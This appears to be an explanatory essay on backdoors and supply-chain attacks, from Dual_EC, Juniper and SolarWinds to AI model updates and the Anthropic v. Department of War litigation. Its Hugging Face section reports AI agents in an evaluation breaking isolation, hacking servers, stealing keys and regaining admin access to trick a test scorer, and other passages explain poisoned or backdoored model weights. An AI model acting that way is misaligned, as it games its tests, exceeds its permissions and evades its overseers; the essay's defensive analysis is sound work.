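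Cryptographers then mostly forgot about it. In September 2013 *The New York Times*, *The Guardian* and ProPublica reported on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Internal memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the weakness, and they described getting the standard through an international body as "a challenge in finesse". Dozens of commercial software libraries still offered Dual_EC, and it was the default in BSAFE, a widely used library from RSA Security. NIST withdrew its recommendation of the generator that September, and Green's *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that RSA warned developers the same month to stop using it. In December Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made Dual_EC the default. NIST formally removed the generator from the standard in 2014.

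Bernstein and colleagues joined seven other researchers to test whether the flaw worked against real web encryption. They did not have the NSA's d, so they replaced the points in four libraries with their own. On a cluster of 16 processors, recovering the state from a connection took at most about two seconds for one version of BSAFE, about an hour for another, and about three hours for Microsoft's library. The attack also works on connections recorded years earlier.

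In a 2014 talk, Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, said the agency had wanted the generator for its own use, expected nobody else to adopt something so slow, and had no objection to other people's parameters. He also said that nobody had met his challenge to critics to generate their own parameters and show the attack working in real life. The team that tested the four libraries had done so and had posted its results the month before the talk. His account omits the certification rule and the reported payment to RSA. Nobody has published d, so the evidence that the NSA kept it is indirect, though strong.

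### The Juniper break-in

In December 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper Networks announced that it had found unauthorized code in ScreenOS, the operating system of its NetScreen firewalls. Customers, including the US government, used the firewalls to run virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry encrypted traffic over the public internet. In *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*, Checkoway, Maskiewicz, Garman and colleagues (2018) reconstructed what had happened by reverse-engineering dozens of versions of ScreenOS.

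Juniper had added Dual_EC in October 2008, with two apparent safeguards. It used its own Q instead of the NSA's. It also meant to feed Dual_EC's output into an older generator, X9.31, and release only X9.31's output, so that no eavesdropper would see the raw Dual_EC output that the attack needs.

The second safeguard never ran, because the part of the program that called Dual_EC shared a counter with the X9.31 loop and set it to 32, the value at which the loop was supposed to stop. The two parts also shared a storage area, so the software treated the 32 bytes of raw Dual_EC output left there as finished random numbers.

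Other changes in the same release also helped an attacker. Juniper lengthened its nonces from 20 bytes, which was too short for the attack, to 32 bytes, enough to expose all 30 bytes of a Dual_EC output. The software also began to prepare nonces in advance, usually before it prepared the secret numbers for the same connection. An eavesdropper with d could then often decrypt a connection from a recording of that connection alone. Checkoway and colleagues knew of no security benefit from nonces longer than 20 bytes. As far as they could tell, Juniper's own engineers made all these changes. The researchers could not determine whether anyone knew the d matching Juniper's Q, because Juniper did not say how it had generated Q.

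By August 2012 an intruder had gained access to Juniper's source code and replaced Q with a different point, presumably one whose d the intruder knew. The intruder also changed the expected answer in a built-in self-test so that the test still passed. Juniper then shipped the altered software in official releases for about three years. The output looked as random as before, so no test of it could have revealed the change.

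Juniper told customers in 2013 that its products should be safe because they used Juniper's own points and passed Dual_EC's output through X9.31. Both statements were wrong by then. An accredited laboratory had also certified the software without noticing that X9.31 never ran.

To confirm the attack, the researchers bought a NetScreen device, installed their own Q, and decrypted three VPN connections using only each connection's recorded traffic. Juniper's first repair restored its old Q and left Dual_EC in place. After the press covered the research, Juniper promised to remove the generator. At a congressional hearing and elsewhere, it did not explain why it had chosen Dual_EC.

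### Nobody but us

NSA staff call a weakness NOBUS, short for "nobody but us", when they believe only their agency can exploit it. Such weaknesses appeal to the NSA because it has to protect US communications while reading other people's. The Clipper chip of 1993 was a public attempt to build one. It was designed to encrypt data securely against everyone except the holders of keys kept for the US government.

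Dual_EC is about as good a case for NOBUS as there could be. As far as is publicly known, no one can break it without d. Finding d would mean breaking elliptic-curve cryptography as a whole, and no such result has appeared since 2007. Defenders of NOBUS can also point out that the Juniper intruder did not steal or calculate the NSA's number, and that Juniper was not using the NSA's Q. Someone able to edit a company's source code could have done damage in many other ways, and someone also added a master password to ScreenOS by April 2013.

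This defense is mathematically correct, but it overlooks how much easier Dual_EC made the intruder's job. Building a hidden way to decrypt traffic into an ordinary program usually takes extensive changes that a colleague might notice. In ScreenOS the mechanism already existed, and the intruder only had to replace one constant and the matching test answer. Keeping d secret protects a particular Q, but it does not stop someone from replacing that Q in a product. An agency that promotes such a design therefore has to rely on the security of every company that adopts it, even though those companies do not know they are guarding a backdoor.

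The agency also has to keep d itself secret for as long as people use the product. The number is short, and a spy could copy it without leaving a trace in any customer's system.

Other NOBUS claims are weaker because they rely on the agency having more skill or computing power than others, as Crypto AG's ciphers did. AI is reducing that advantage. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using its Mythos Preview model found a way to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affects systems now in use, but an agency that leaves a weakness in place because it believes nobody else can find it takes a bigger risk than it did a few years ago.

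### The curve seeds

The NSA had supplied other unexplained numbers, which turned out to be harmless. In 2000 NIST published a set of elliptic curves that now protect much of the internet. For each curve, a hash function scrambles a starting number, called a seed, and the result sets one of the numbers in the curve's equation. The hash prevents a designer from choosing a curve directly, but the designer could still try different seeds until one gave a curve with a secret weakness. NIST published the seeds without saying where the NSA had got them.

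These seeds are separate from the constants in Dual_EC (Schneier, *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, 2023), but Dual_EC gave people a reason to suspect them (Cook, *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, 2026). Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who reportedly made the seeds, remembered hashing a joke, something like a request that he and a colleague get a raise, but he could not remember the exact words. He died in 2023. That year the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda offered $12,288 for the exact words, or triple that if the winner gave it to charity (Robinson, *A Good Day for Cryptography*, 2026).

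Anthropic solved the puzzle in October 2026, and its *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) sums up the answer as "It's just timestamps". An employee had asked an internal Claude model to find the origin of the seeds, which took it less than half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). The model set aside the story about the joke and tried random number generators that programmers commonly used in the 1990s. In several seeds, certain bits were always zero, which is typical of a generator called lrand48. The model reconstructed that generator's internal state from the seeds and ran it backward to its starting value, which was the time on the computer's clock. The ten starting times it recovered fell between May 1997 and April 1998.

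Like the attack on Dual_EC, this recovers a generator's state from its output. But anyone can recover lrand48's state, and doing so does no harm here because the seeds were always public.

In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) reports that his own program produced the same seeds. He also calculated how much freedom the NSA had to cheat. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, or roughly 2²⁶. If the agency could have picked any of those seconds, and any of the first 16 usable curves that followed, it had about 2³⁰ choices, or a billion. The most serious known proposal for hiding a weakness in the curves needed about 2⁷⁰. Valsorda concludes that 2³⁰ is too few for any NOBUS backdoor. The NSA also skipped about half of the usable seeds, and nobody has worked out why.

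For years the curve seeds and the Dual_EC constants looked much the same to an outsider, because the same agency had supplied both and explained neither. Yet nobody ever found a weakness in the curves, while the evidence against Dual_EC was much stronger even before the Snowden documents. A published method showed exactly how its designer could exploit it, and there was no good reason to prefer such a slow generator. A missing explanation is therefore a good reason to ask for one, and perhaps to use something else, but it is weak evidence of a backdoor.

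People who allege a backdoor can also have interests at stake. In the early 1990s the NSA developed a signature method called DSA. Koblitz and Menezes (2015) recall in *A Riddle Wrapped in an Enigma* that supporters of RSA, a competing method, bitterly opposed DSA and claimed that the NSA had put a backdoor in it.

Unfounded suspicion also does harm. Valsorda started the bounty partly because speculation was damaging confidence in sound cryptography. The NSA could have prevented most of that speculation by publishing a short program and ten timestamps in 2000. An AI developer has no equally easy way to clear its name, since proving where a model's weights came from would mean opening its training data to outsiders and repeating a very expensive training run.

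### Shared components in AI

AI has no standard quite like NIST's, but many products depend on the same few components, mostly because they are free and convenient.

The first of these is data. Many developers train on text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so a passage planted on the web could end up in several companies' models. Whoever planted it would have little control over the result, because each developer filters the text differently. A trigger planted this way would also be a poor NOBUS weakness, because the text used to train it into the model would be in a public archive where anyone might find it.

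Base models are closer to Dual_EC. Many companies download an open-weight model and fine-tune it instead of training their own. Their products then depend on numbers that somebody else chose and whose origin they cannot check. Cryptographers have proved that a designer can lock a backdoor in some kinds of model with a secret key, much as d locks Dual_EC. Juniper's experience suggests that such a lock would not keep other attackers out, because an intruder who can replace the weights can install a different backdoor. A company that stores a hash of the weights beside the file has the same problem that Juniper had with its self-test, because the intruder can change both the weights and the hash.

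Many suppliers also run their models on the same open-source programs, such as vLLM. Anyone can read the code, which makes a crude backdoor risky to plant. Still, several experienced researchers missed the shared counter when they read Juniper's generator code, even though they knew it probably contained a bug.

Serving systems also depend on ordinary encryption libraries, so a generator like Dual_EC would endanger an AI company even if nobody tampered with its models. An agency that knew d and could tap the network could read users' conversations without the supplier's help. It might also be able to forge updates. Signing a file with DSA, or with its elliptic-curve version, uses a secret random number, and anyone who can predict that number can calculate the signing key from a single signature. If a developer signed its weights this way with numbers from such a generator, the agency could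 sign altered weights.

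## Trusted updates used to deliver an attack

A forged signature on an update is valuable to an attacker because computers install signed updates without asking anyone. Someone who emails a malicious file has to persuade the recipient to open it, but an update comes from a supplier the user already trusts, often installs itself, and may get full control of the machine. Standard security advice is to install updates quickly, since known flaws stay open until then. The supplier's server also receives at least the internet address of every computer that requests an update, so whoever controls the server can send one customer a different file from everyone else.

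An attacker can tamper with an update at any of four steps. Programmers write the source code, which is the readable text of a program. A build system turns that text into the file that computers run. The supplier then signs the file with a secret key, and a delivery server sends it to users. The signature helps only against tampering after the file is signed.

| Point of attack | What the attacker does | Would a signature check expose it? |
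|---|---|---|
| Source code | Adds harmful code to the program's text | No, the supplier signs the result |
| Build system | Changes the program during the build | No, the supplier signs the result |
| Signing key | Steals the key or forges its signature | No, the signature looks genuine |
| Delivery server | Sends some or all users a different file | Yes, if their computers check |

### Forging Microsoft's signature

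In May 2012 security researchers announced that they had found Flame, a spying program, on computers in Iran and other Middle Eastern countries. The security company Kaspersky estimated that the program had infected about 1,000 machines. *The Washington Post* reported the following month that the United States and Israel had developed it together.

Flame spread partly through a fake Windows update. An infected computer directed others on the same local network to connect to the internet through it. When one of them requested updates from Microsoft, the infected computer sent back a copy of Flame. Windows would install the copy only if it had a valid Microsoft signature, and the attackers had one, although nobody had stolen Microsoft's key.

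They got it from a minor licensing service. Microsoft automatically issued certificates to business customers who ran its Terminal Server software. A certificate is a signed statement of what a key may do, and these were meant only for licensing. But Microsoft's system still signed them using MD5, an old hash function. A signature covers a document's hash, so it is also valid for any other document with the same hash. In 2004, researchers had published pairs of files with matching MD5 hashes, and in 2008 a team used about 200 PlayStation 3 consoles to forge a certificate this way.

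Flame's makers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash. One was a harmless certificate of the kind Microsoft's service issued, and the other could sign Windows software. They had the service sign the harmless one and copied the signature onto the other. To make the hashes match, they had to predict the serial number and time that the service would fill in. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer, found that they had used an unpublished version of the collision attack, so at least one government's codebreakers had done original work on a hash function that academics already considered broken.

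Microsoft stopped trusting the certificates in June 2012, eight years after the first MD5 collisions were published. The same trick could work on AI models. An insider could prepare a clean and a poisoned set of weights with the same MD5 hash, let outside testers examine the clean set, and then ship the poisoned one. As far as anyone knows, using SHA-256 instead prevents this.

### Valid signatures on altered software

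SolarWinds, a Texas company, sells a program called Orion that large organizations use to manage their networks. Hackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered the company's systems by September 2019. In February 2020 they placed a program on the server that built Orion. When a build started, this program replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, then restored the original when the build finished.

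Programmers who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong. SolarWinds signed the update as usual and began sending it to customers in March. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks on each machine, so that any strange network traffic would not start right after installation.

Up to 18,000 SolarWinds customers installed an altered version of its software that contained a backdoor. The security company FireEye discovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. In February 2021, the White House said the hackers had gone on to break into nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, less than 1% of those who had installed the backdoor. The signature check worked correctly when it passed the altered files, because they really did come from SolarWinds.

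One defense against this kind of attack is for several parties to build the program separately from the same source code and compare the results. Any difference points to tampering in one of the builds. For an AI model, the equivalent of a build is the training run. Even an outsider who could afford to repeat the run would usually get different weights, because of small differences in how the chips round and order their calculations. A mismatch therefore would not prove tampering. An attacker who altered a training run and left the stored data clean would be harder to catch than the SolarWinds hackers were.

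### A contributor who became a maintainer

The XZ Utils backdoor came from one of the program's own maintainers. XZ Utils is a set of free compression tools found on most Linux systems, and for years one volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements. Other accounts, which nobody has traced to real people, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and soon began publishing official releases.

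The releases of February and March 2024 contained a backdoor. Jia Tan hid the harmful program in files that looked like test data. The instructions for unpacking it were in the release packages that Linux distributors download, but not in the public source code where other programmers would have looked.

The backdoor targeted SSH, the standard tool for logging in to a remote server. Like Dual_EC, it was a NOBUS design, because an attacker could run commands on an affected machine only by signing them with a particular secret key.

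Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine took about half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux distributions, but not their stable releases. Nobody has established who Jia Tan was. The only evidence suggesting a government is that the work took more than two years of patience.

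The open-source programs that run AI models also accept work from outside contributors, and a maintainer of one such program could reach many suppliers at once. The extra half second that alerted Freund would not stand out in a chatbot, because response times vary by seconds with the length of the answer and the number of other users.

### A dozen chosen victims

In a recent state-linked attack, hackers exploited the update system of Notepad++, a free text editor popular with programmers, without needing access to its source code, builds or keys. From June 2025, they controlled the rented server that told the program where to find its updates, according to the developer's statement, which the French academic security team CERT-Renater reproduced in *Notepad++ Hijacked by State-Sponsored Hackers* (2026). They sent selected users to a malicious file and everyone else to the real one. The updater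 did not properly check the signatures on its downloads.

The attackers lost access to the server on September 2, when the hosting company installed routine system updates. They still had passwords for its internal services, which could have let them redirect users until December 2. The developer's security adviser thinks the attacks stopped on November 10.

Kaspersky's *The Notepad++ supply chain attack* (2026) describes about a dozen targeted machines belonging to individuals in Vietnam, El Salvador and Australia, a government body in the Philippines, a financial organization in El Salvador and an IT company in Vietnam. The company could see attacks only through its own products, so the real number is probably higher. The attackers changed their malicious files and servers about once a month, which made it harder to link one infection to another.

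Researchers agree that a Chinese state group was probably responsible for the Notepad++ attack, but they disagree about which one. The security company Rapid7 blames Lotus Blossom, according to Help Net Security's *Notepad++ supply chain attack*, while the researcher Kevin Beaumont blames Violet Typhoon, according to Help Net Security's *How state-sponsored attackers hijacked Notepad++ updates*.

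In December 2025, the developer first fixed the updater by making it check each installer's signature and certificate. He later also began signing the server's message that gives the update's location. Ordinary signature checks would have stopped this attack, but not the attacks on SolarWinds and XZ Utils.

The hackers who compromised SolarWinds had to send their backdoor to thousands of organizations they had no interest in, any of which might have found it. Attackers can avoid that risk by choosing victims at the delivery server, as the Notepad++ attackers did. Their operation still did not stay secret for especially long, because each victim received a file that a security company could collect and study.

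### How AI systems get their updates

A hosted model leaves no such file with the user, so anyone investigating a secret change to one would need the supplier's own records.

Software that uses a hosted model specifies the model by name, and some names do not refer to a fixed version. In 2024, for example, OpenAI's "gpt-4o" first referred to a version dated May 13 and later to one dated August 6. Customers' programs began getting answers from different weights without the customers changing anything. Businesses that need consistent behavior can instead request a snapshot, a version with a date in its name that the supplier promises not to retrain or replace.

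A dated model snapshot helps guard against unplanned changes, but it is weak protection against secret ones. Customers have only the supplier's word that the model has not changed since that date. The snapshot also covers only the weights, so the supplier can still change the filters, the router and any instructions it adds. In August 2025, updates to Anthropic's serving system damaged some of Claude's answers even though customers were requesting the same model by the same name.

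Users of open-weight models have more control, but many also identify a model only by its name. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security* describes the usual steps for adding a public model to a program, and its sample commands give only the model's name. On Hugging Face, such a command fetches the current version. The model's owner, or anyone who has stolen the owner's access token, can replace the files under the same name at any time. A user can avoid this by specifying the exact version, which Hugging Face identifies by a hash, and keeping a copy.

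Some model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. The older "pickle" format can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads the model. A newer format, safetensors, stores only the model's weights, which are numbers, and their labels. Switching to it removes this danger but would not remove a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is also stored as numbers.

AI updates are also harder to review than ordinary software updates. A typical software patch changes a few files, and a reviewer can read the differences. A newly trained model may differ from the last version in nearly every weight. Comparing the two versions would expose a small planted change, like the one Microsoft's researchers made, if the rest of the model had stayed the same, but not if the change arrived with months of legitimate retraining. The Pentagon, which fears that Anthropic might send it an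 altered model, would therefore find it hard to check by inspecting the files. Signed releases and public logs of every version would at least reveal a file that the supplier had not published.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open weights. OpenAI was evaluating the agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. No government was behind the break-in.

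METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor to OpenAI to study the agents' messages and reasoning. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), states that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

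Many of the agents had received exercises that were unintentionally impossible. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them. Hugging Face had only the intruders' actions to go on, and its timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), instead describes an attempt to steal the solutions.

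The agents got in through an uploaded dataset. Hugging Face's machines automatically process datasets so that visitors can preview them, and on July 11 an agent published one that made a machine reveal its passwords. Other agents soon found a way to run commands. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of these machines and gained administrator-level control across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after first running code on one. They downloaded four private code repositories.

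On July 13 they got closer to the update channel by modifying one of Hugging Face's private source code repositories, proposing the change for inclusion, and making the company's automated build system run code that contacted an outside computer. This gave them access to the source code and the build system, the points of attack in the XZ Utils and SolarWinds cases. The proposal was closed without becoming part of any release.

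Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reports no evidence of tampering with public models and says the company checked its software packages and found them clean. The company's later timeline, which reconstructs about 17,600 actions, lists five datasets as the only customer content the agents accessed. METR's team did not examine how far the agents got, so this evidence comes from the two companies involved. It is still fairly convincing, because the agents were after a test scorer and had no reason to alter anyone's weights.

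An intelligence agency would have had different aims and might not have needed the break-in. On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and confirmed that the accounts could write to the site. Someone with such a credential can replace the models in that account without attacking Hugging Face's servers. The damage would depend on whose accounts they were, which OpenAI's report does not disclose.

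The agents were also much easier to detect than a careful spy would be, and OpenAI still overlooked several warnings. They hijacked two Hugging Face accounts and began sending strange files to the site on May 13, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI's staff found the agents' activity on June 27 after a security alert, but decided not to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on July 20, a week after it had ended. Until then, Hugging Face did not know who had attacked it.

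Another part of the incident took place inside OpenAI, where research computers fetched software from an internal store that kept copies of outside packages. Starting on July 9, agents made the store save their own package under the name of a trusted one. Any computer that later requested the trusted package would have received theirs and run it, though OpenAI found no sign that any did. The agents wanted to replace the target of their hacking exercise with an easier one, but the same method could deliver an altered model or serving program to a company that fetches them by name.

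Agents also stole the key that this store used to sign administrators' access passes. OpenAI's report describes how, on July 19, agents running a different model found the stolen key material in the store and used it to give themselves administrator access again. The key signed logins, not software releases, but a stolen release key would cause the same problem, because removing an intruder does not disable a copied key.

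### Could AI weaken the signatures themselves?

Flame's makers exploited a hash function already known to be weak. AI models are now finding new attacks, including one on the proposed HAWK signature scheme that Anthropic reported earlier in 2026.

On December 2, 2026, the NSA and two other US agencies said in a joint statement that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the affected systems and judged that there was no immediate and widespread threat, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026). But in its own notice the same day, the NSA called the discoveries and possible advances in quantum computing a "significant threat", according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. The two assessments are compatible, because a weakness can be serious for a few systems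 without endangering most of them.

Two days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two US post-quantum standards, which are meant to stay secure even if someone builds a quantum computer large enough to break today's methods. Experts consider the attack far too weak to break either standard as used today, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems*. It is unclear whether the agencies' statement refers to anything more serious. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote "Yes, we were briefed on something" and said he could not yet give all the details, according to the Associated Press report *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, published by WPXI.

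The security of RSA signatures depends on how hard it is to factor a large number, and many suppliers once used numbers of 1,024 bits. NIST stopped approving these for new signatures at the end of 2013. By its ratings, a 2,048-bit key takes about four billion times as much work to break. If an attack made 1,024-bit keys practical to break, an attacker could forge updates for equipment that still accepts them. The same attack could leave current RSA keys safe, and it would not directly affect elliptic-curve or post-quantum signatures.

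If a developer learns that its signature scheme is weak, it can sign its weights again with a better one and tell users to reject the old signatures. This works because a forged signature is useful only while some computer still accepts the old key. Switching to a better cipher doesn't protect encrypted messages that an agency has already recorded, which it can read whenever it finds a method.

This is much harder with hardware. Many computers check their firmware, the basic software that starts the machine, using a public key that the manufacturer fixed in a chip. The NSA warns that such checks may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and advises agencies to prioritize quantum-resistant versions and plan to replace equipment. An attacker who could forge firmware signatures for an AI server would control the machine at a level below the software that runs the model. The attacker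 could then change the weights in memory even if their signature was valid, as in Eclypsium's demonstration.

For now, the NSA knows which systems the new discoveries affect, and most users of those systems do not. In principle, this gives the NSA an advantage over them, although it would end if everyone upgraded, as the agency is urging. The information is also worth stealing, and hackers tied to China are suspected of breaching networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to a *New York Times* report relayed in Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026).

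The NSA also advises agencies to list every place where they depend on digital signatures. Flame is a good reason to start there, because Microsoft had known for years that MD5 was unsafe but still used it in one licensing service.

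## Who can change a model after delivery: Anthropic v. Department of War

In 2026 the US Department of War feared that Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, might secretly alter or disable models that the military was using. This is the reverse of a government secretly using a supplier's models against the people who rely on them. But the lawsuits that followed produced sworn evidence about who can change a model after delivery, a subject that suppliers and agencies rarely discuss in public.

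### How the dispute began

The department began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, in March 2025. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and it thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. The department did not want a supplier to be able to veto lawful military operations.

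On February 24, 2026, War Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept his terms. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defense, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second that the government can't do without it.

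Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On March 3 Hegseth signed two formal designations under separate procurement laws. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that one law sends challenges straight to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic challenged the other designation, together with the February orders, before Judge Rita Lin in California.

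### The Pentagon's claims and the evidence

Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, made the technical case in a four-page memorandum dated March 2. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the department would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

One of his reasons for distrust was that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports identified the operation as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). The record does not show what concerned the executive. Amodei told the department before the ban that Anthropic did not object to the operation, and Michael identified no attempt to interfere with it.

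| Michael's claim | Evidence that the government did not rebut |
|---|---|
| Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation | Anthropic cannot reach or shut down a deployed model |
| Anthropic could alter Claude's behavior during an operation | A deployed model is static, and changing it means training a new model to replace it |
| Claude could "drift", or get worse as Anthropic adds new data | A deployed model does not change on its own |
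| Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors | The department and cloud providers test each new model before approving it |

This evidence came from sworn statements by Anthropic's chief science officer and by Ramasamy, its head of public sector. Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or the department's main contractor, and it cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

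The testers give each new model prompts that resemble real work, then compare its answers with people's answers and with baseline results from models. Anthropic responds to the testers' questions and requests but does not run or supervise the tests.

Michael also used "drift" in an unusual way. Engineers normally use the word when a fixed model loses accuracy because the world has changed since its training. This can happen to Claude on a military network, but it does not give Anthropic any control over the model.

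Lin did not have anyone inspect the military's systems, so her findings depend on these statements. The statements are still stronger evidence than a company's word alone, because the department controls its own networks and did not contradict Anthropic, though it had good reason to.

The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael swore that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version of Claude and that real-time access was not the department's "true concern".

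Lin treated the shift as a sign that the stated reasons were a pretext. The shift also gave the department a better argument, because a supplier controls how it trains the next model and a customer cannot read the weights to see what the supplier intended. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on whether the company could be trusted.

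### Two definitions of a supply chain risk

The two laws define the risk in similar language, but the differences decided much of the litigation.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What might they do? | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
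| Where does it apply? | The department's national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Which court ruled? | Northern District of California, August 27, 2026 | D.C. Circuit, September 25, 2026 |
| Who won? | Anthropic, on most claims | The government, 2–1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 concerns covert acts and hacks, while Anthropic had stated its position openly in contract talks. Congress wrote the law out of concern about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the department's own 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". Many defense suppliers could hide an unwanted function in an update, and Lin saw no reason to think Anthropic would. She reasoned that the law would not limit the secretary at all if asking awkward questions and refusing a contract term were enough to make a supplier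 an adversary.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. The record contained no discussion of less intrusive measures, and Michael had written the risk assessment, which the rules assign to the under secretary for intelligence. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

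Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute filed a brief for the government in the other case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a critical AI supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This concern is reasonable even if nobody suspects sabotage, because a commander must know in advance what a system will refuse to do. But the department could address it by buying a different model, without calling the supplier an adversary.

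### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had already shown some sympathy for the government's position in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while the case was pending. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the department obtains AI during an active military conflict.

In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation under Section 4713, holding that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks. The majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, the company's motives do not matter. The judges had "no reason to doubt" that its intentions were noble, according to *Federal court says Pentagon can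 label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, an Associated Press report on myMotherLode. Katsas called the manipulation a "certainty" because Anthropic openly trains Claude this way, RedState notes.

This reasoning applies even if Anthropic has no access to a delivered model. The majority thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform national security tasks that the contract allowed. At the May hearing, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

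The majority also accepted that the department could make a "clean break" instead of reviewing Claude's uses system by system, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains.

The two courts seem to describe Claude differently. Lin found that Anthropic's limits on military use were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means of enforcing them. The D.C. Circuit majority relied on Anthropic's statements that it builds restrictions into the model. Both descriptions can be accurate. Training can make a model refuse some kinds of task wherever it runs, but Anthropic cannot learn from a copy on the department's systems that someone has broken the contract, or send that copy new restrictions.

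The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, since Section 3252 requires hostile intent and Section 4713 does not. But that difference does not explain why the courts disagreed about the government's motives. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had acted because of the contract dispute, and noted that the department had kept working with Anthropic through years of its public advocacy on AI safety. The courts may have disagreed partly because Lin was also reviewing the February 27 orders, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of "arrogance".

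### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson would have ruled for Anthropic. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, so it should cover only deceptive or subversive manipulation. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government label any contractor a supply chain risk for enforcing lawful restrictions in good faith. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports, apparently in error, that she thought Anthropic met the definition. This contradicts National Law Review's account and her remarks in May. According to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*, she said then that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

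National Law Review shares her concern that the majority's definition is too broad. Under that definition, a company that can cut off customers for not paying could "deny" the government access to a product, and any developer that sends out updates could "manipulate" one.

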